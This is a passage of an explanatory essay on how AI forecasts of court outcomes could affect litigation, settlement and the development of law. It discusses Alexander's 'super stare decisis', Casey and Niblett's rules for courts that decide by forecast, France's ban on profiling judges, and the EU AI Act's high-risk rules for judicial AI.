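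So far, the mix of cases in the court record has changed more than the record has shrunk. Federal trials had become rare long before forecasts were any good, and the new suits add thousands of dismissals. In civil rights cases, according to *The New Pro Se*, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. A prediction system that ignored this change could rate civil rights claims as weaker than before, and so undervalue the claims of people who do have lawyers.

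A forecast that is too low can also keep lawyers from bringing the cases that would correct it. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings on a $100,000 claim and pays the $10,000 trial cost needs a 30% chance of winning to break even. Suppose courts have become more favorable to a type of claim, so that its true chance is 35%, but a tool trained on older rulings puts it at 20%. Lawyers who rely on the tool turn the claim down, so there are no new rulings to raise the forecast.

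### Novel claims and frozen law

Alexander calls this problem legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's past outputs become its only inputs. Her main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa, for twins whom Emily had conceived by artificial insemination while they were together. The statute used the words "mother" and "father", and no California court had ruled on such a case. The court reasoned from loosely related precedents, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and made Elisa pay.

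Alexander doubts that a forecasting tool would have predicted this. Lawyers who relied on such tools would turn away clients like Emily, and courts would stop receiving the unusual cases through which judge-made law adapts. She calls the result "super stare decisis", after the Latin term for following precedent. Lawyers can behave this way without AI. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers had come to consider discrimination claims hard to win and were taking wage claims instead, so some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer.

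Current language models are better at analogies than the systems Alexander was writing about, and one might now give Emily B. a fair chance. But even if every tool had correctly put her chance at 20%, a lawyer who needed 30% would still have refused the case, although a win would also help later families in her position, who contribute nothing to its cost. Accurate forecasts make it easier for lawyers to avoid suits that mainly benefit people other than the client.

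Alexander answers her own argument by noting that lawyers who can identify sure winners can use them to pay for risky cases. Some lawyers also take cases for reasons other than profit. A county district attorney filed the Elisa B. suit, so it did not depend on a private lawyer's willingness to take risks. Cheaper litigation also makes risky claims easier to take on. If the trial cost falls to $5,000, the lawyer in the example breaks even at a 15% chance of winning and will take the claim with a 20% forecast. A single successful suit can establish a new rule, so the law can keep adapting even if most lawyers become more cautious. The growth in self-representation probably does little to change the law, because people who represent themselves almost never win.

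Some of Alexander's remedies would interfere with settlement more than others. She suggests training systems on extra examples of novel claims that succeeded. This would raise the forecasts for such claims but also make them poorly calibrated, and a plaintiff with an inflated forecast is harder to settle with. Her other proposals avoid this problem. Law firms would not turn anyone away because of a forecast alone, and government agencies would monitor which claims private lawyers were dropping and bring some of them.

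Benjamin Alarie, co-founder of the tax-forecasting company Blue J, wants the law to be predictable. He argues that enough data and better methods could one day remove nearly all legal uncertainty, a state he calls the legal singularity. A company could then find out whether a worker counts as an employee before hiring him, rather than through a lawsuit. In an interview for *Can AI Make Justice More Just?* (Tews, 2026), he also discussed how AI could make the legal system more accessible. Although Alarie's company sells predictions, Alexander accepts part of his argument, since uncertainty is one reason legal advice is expensive.

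The benefits and risks of predictable rulings mostly arise in different areas of law. Predictability is most valuable where the rule is settled and people need to know how it applies to them, as in much of tax law. Legislatures also revise tax rules often, so it would do limited harm if courts stopped changing how they rule on them. It would do more harm where a statute doesn't address how people now live, as was true of the parentage law in 2005.

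### When a court rules by forecast

The discussion so far assumes that judges will go on deciding cases as they do now. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett consider what would happen if courts used forecasts to decide cases, a question they first explored in *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (2020). Several governments have considered using AI to reduce backlogs. Because a forecast is a probability, someone would have to decide how to turn it into a ruling.

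The obvious rule is that the plaintiff wins whenever the forecast is above 50%. Civil courts already decide facts this way. If an image-recognition system estimates an 80% chance that a blurry number plate belongs to the defendant's driver, a court should find that it does, because there is a true answer and choosing the likelier one produces the fewest mistakes. Casey and Niblett compare this to guessing the colour of balls drawn from an urn with 80 black and 20 white. Always guessing black is right 80 times in 100, while guessing black 80% of the time and white 20% of the time is right about 68 times.

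A forecast of an 80% chance that a court would treat a driver as an employee means that courts would do so in about 80 of 100 similar cases. Under the 50% rule, in which the plaintiff wins whenever the forecast is above 50%, all 100 plaintiffs would win. The rule would change the outcome in about 20 of those cases, even if every forecast were accurate.

The effect on settlements would be even larger, because parties bargain over what a court would do. Two sides who agree that the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $1 million settle today for about $800,000. Under the 50% rule she would be certain to win, so they would settle for close to $1 million. A plaintiff with a 20% chance would get nothing instead of about $200,000. Claims with a 49% and a 51% chance of winning settle for almost the same amount today, but under the rule the first would be worthless and the second would be worth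 the full sum. In the running example, parties who accepted a forecast of 55% would settle near $100,000 instead of between $45,000 and $75,000.

Casey and Niblett expect parties to keep disagreeing under such a rule, even though both sides could run the court's system and see the answer. Different statistical models can give 49% and 51% on identical facts, so parties would argue about which model the court should use. They would also argue about the facts that go into it, so mutual optimism could persist. If the plaintiff is 75% sure that the court will accept facts that push the forecast above 50%, and the defendant thinks there is a 35% chance of that, they are 40 points apart again.

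Casey and Niblett consider three other ways to use a forecast, and each has its own cost.

| How the court uses the forecast | An 80% claim for $1 million settles near | A 20% claim settles near | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff wins if it is above 50% | $1 million | Nothing | Tiny differences near 50% decide everything |
| Award in proportion to the forecast | $800,000 | $200,000 | Defendants with a 2% chance of losing always pay something |
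| Random draw at the forecast odds | $800,000 | $200,000 | Identical cases end differently by lottery |
| Forecast decides only below 5% or above 95% | $800,000 | $200,000 | Some cases still end differently than under a judge |

Using forecasts only for easy cases looks the most practical. It resembles one of Shah and Levy's ideas for coping with the new filings, a lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. But it may not save much time, because Lera and colleagues' model put the probability of a win or a loss above 90% for only about one document in twenty. Lowering that threshold would cover more cases but would bring back the problems of the 50% rule. A judge could instead treat the forecast as one consideration among many, but would then still have to attend to every case.

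### What the law allows

France restricts one kind of data used to forecast court outcomes. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling judges this way could lead to pressure on them or lead litigants to pick a favourable court.

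The ban does not cover forecasts that ignore who the judge is. American evidence suggests that these forecasts lose little accuracy, since information about judges added comparatively little to Lera and colleagues' model. The ban probably harms research more, because nobody can use judges' names to show that a particular judge treats one kind of litigant worse.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. It classes as high-risk any AI that a court uses, or that someone uses on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. *Recital 61* gives possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. *Clashing Frameworks* explains that the category also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution when the process produces legal effects for the parties. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow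 human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force from 27 July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that drafts small-claims decisions and one that finds similar past cases and suggests an outcome to the judge. Transcription software and chatbots that explain court procedure are not high-risk. Any of the methods in Casey and Niblett's table would therefore count as high-risk. Letting the forecast decide alone would also raise a problem under the EU's data protection law, which, according to Alexander, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely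 automated decisions.

The list does not include forecasts that a court or mediator shows to the parties to help them settle. Such a forecast does not feed into a judge's decision, which suggests it falls outside the category. But a signed settlement binds both sides, so a mediator's forecast arguably contributes to an outcome with legal effects. A lawyer's or insurer's own forecasting tool is outside the category because no court or dispute-resolution body uses it. The heaviest duties may therefore apply to shared forecasts, which do the most to narrow the gap between the parties' beliefs, and not to private forecasts, which can widen it. Oversight of anything a court endorses makes sense, but if compliance is expensive, courts may not offer forecasts, and litigants would then rely on their own chatbots.

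### Whether more settlement is better

A settlement in the running example saves the parties $30,000 and also saves the court's time. The American law professor Owen Fiss made the best-known objection to settlement in 1984, arguing that settlements often reflect the parties' unequal resources and deprive courts of the chance to interpret the law.

How much precedent is lost when parties settle depends on the kind of dispute. A jury's finding about which witness to believe guides nobody else, so settling loses little. A ruling on whether delivery drivers are employees can guide thousands of contracts, and it saves more than it cost if it prevents even two later trials like the one in the running example. Niblett and Yoon expect AI to be most useful when the parties disagree only about how a rule applies, and these are often the disputes whose rulings would help other people most. Once a question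 has a clear answer, more rulings on it add little, so the main loss comes from settling the first few cases that raise it.

Cheaper litigation can also shift settlements in favour of the side whose costs fall more, even when both sides hold the same forecast. If both put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and split the settlement range equally, they settle for $55,000. If AI halves only the defendant's trial costs, they settle for $50,000. If it halves only the plaintiff's, they settle for $57,500. A large company that automates its defence will therefore pay less for the same claims, even if the law and the evidence don't change.

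Settlements based on accurate forecasts also reflect the court's failings, as settlements in Mexico City reflected delays and unpaid judgments. When most cases settle, the court has fewer visible failures to answer for. Courts can partly offset this by recording what each settlement paid, as in Mexico City, so that outsiders can check whether forecasts leave people worse off.
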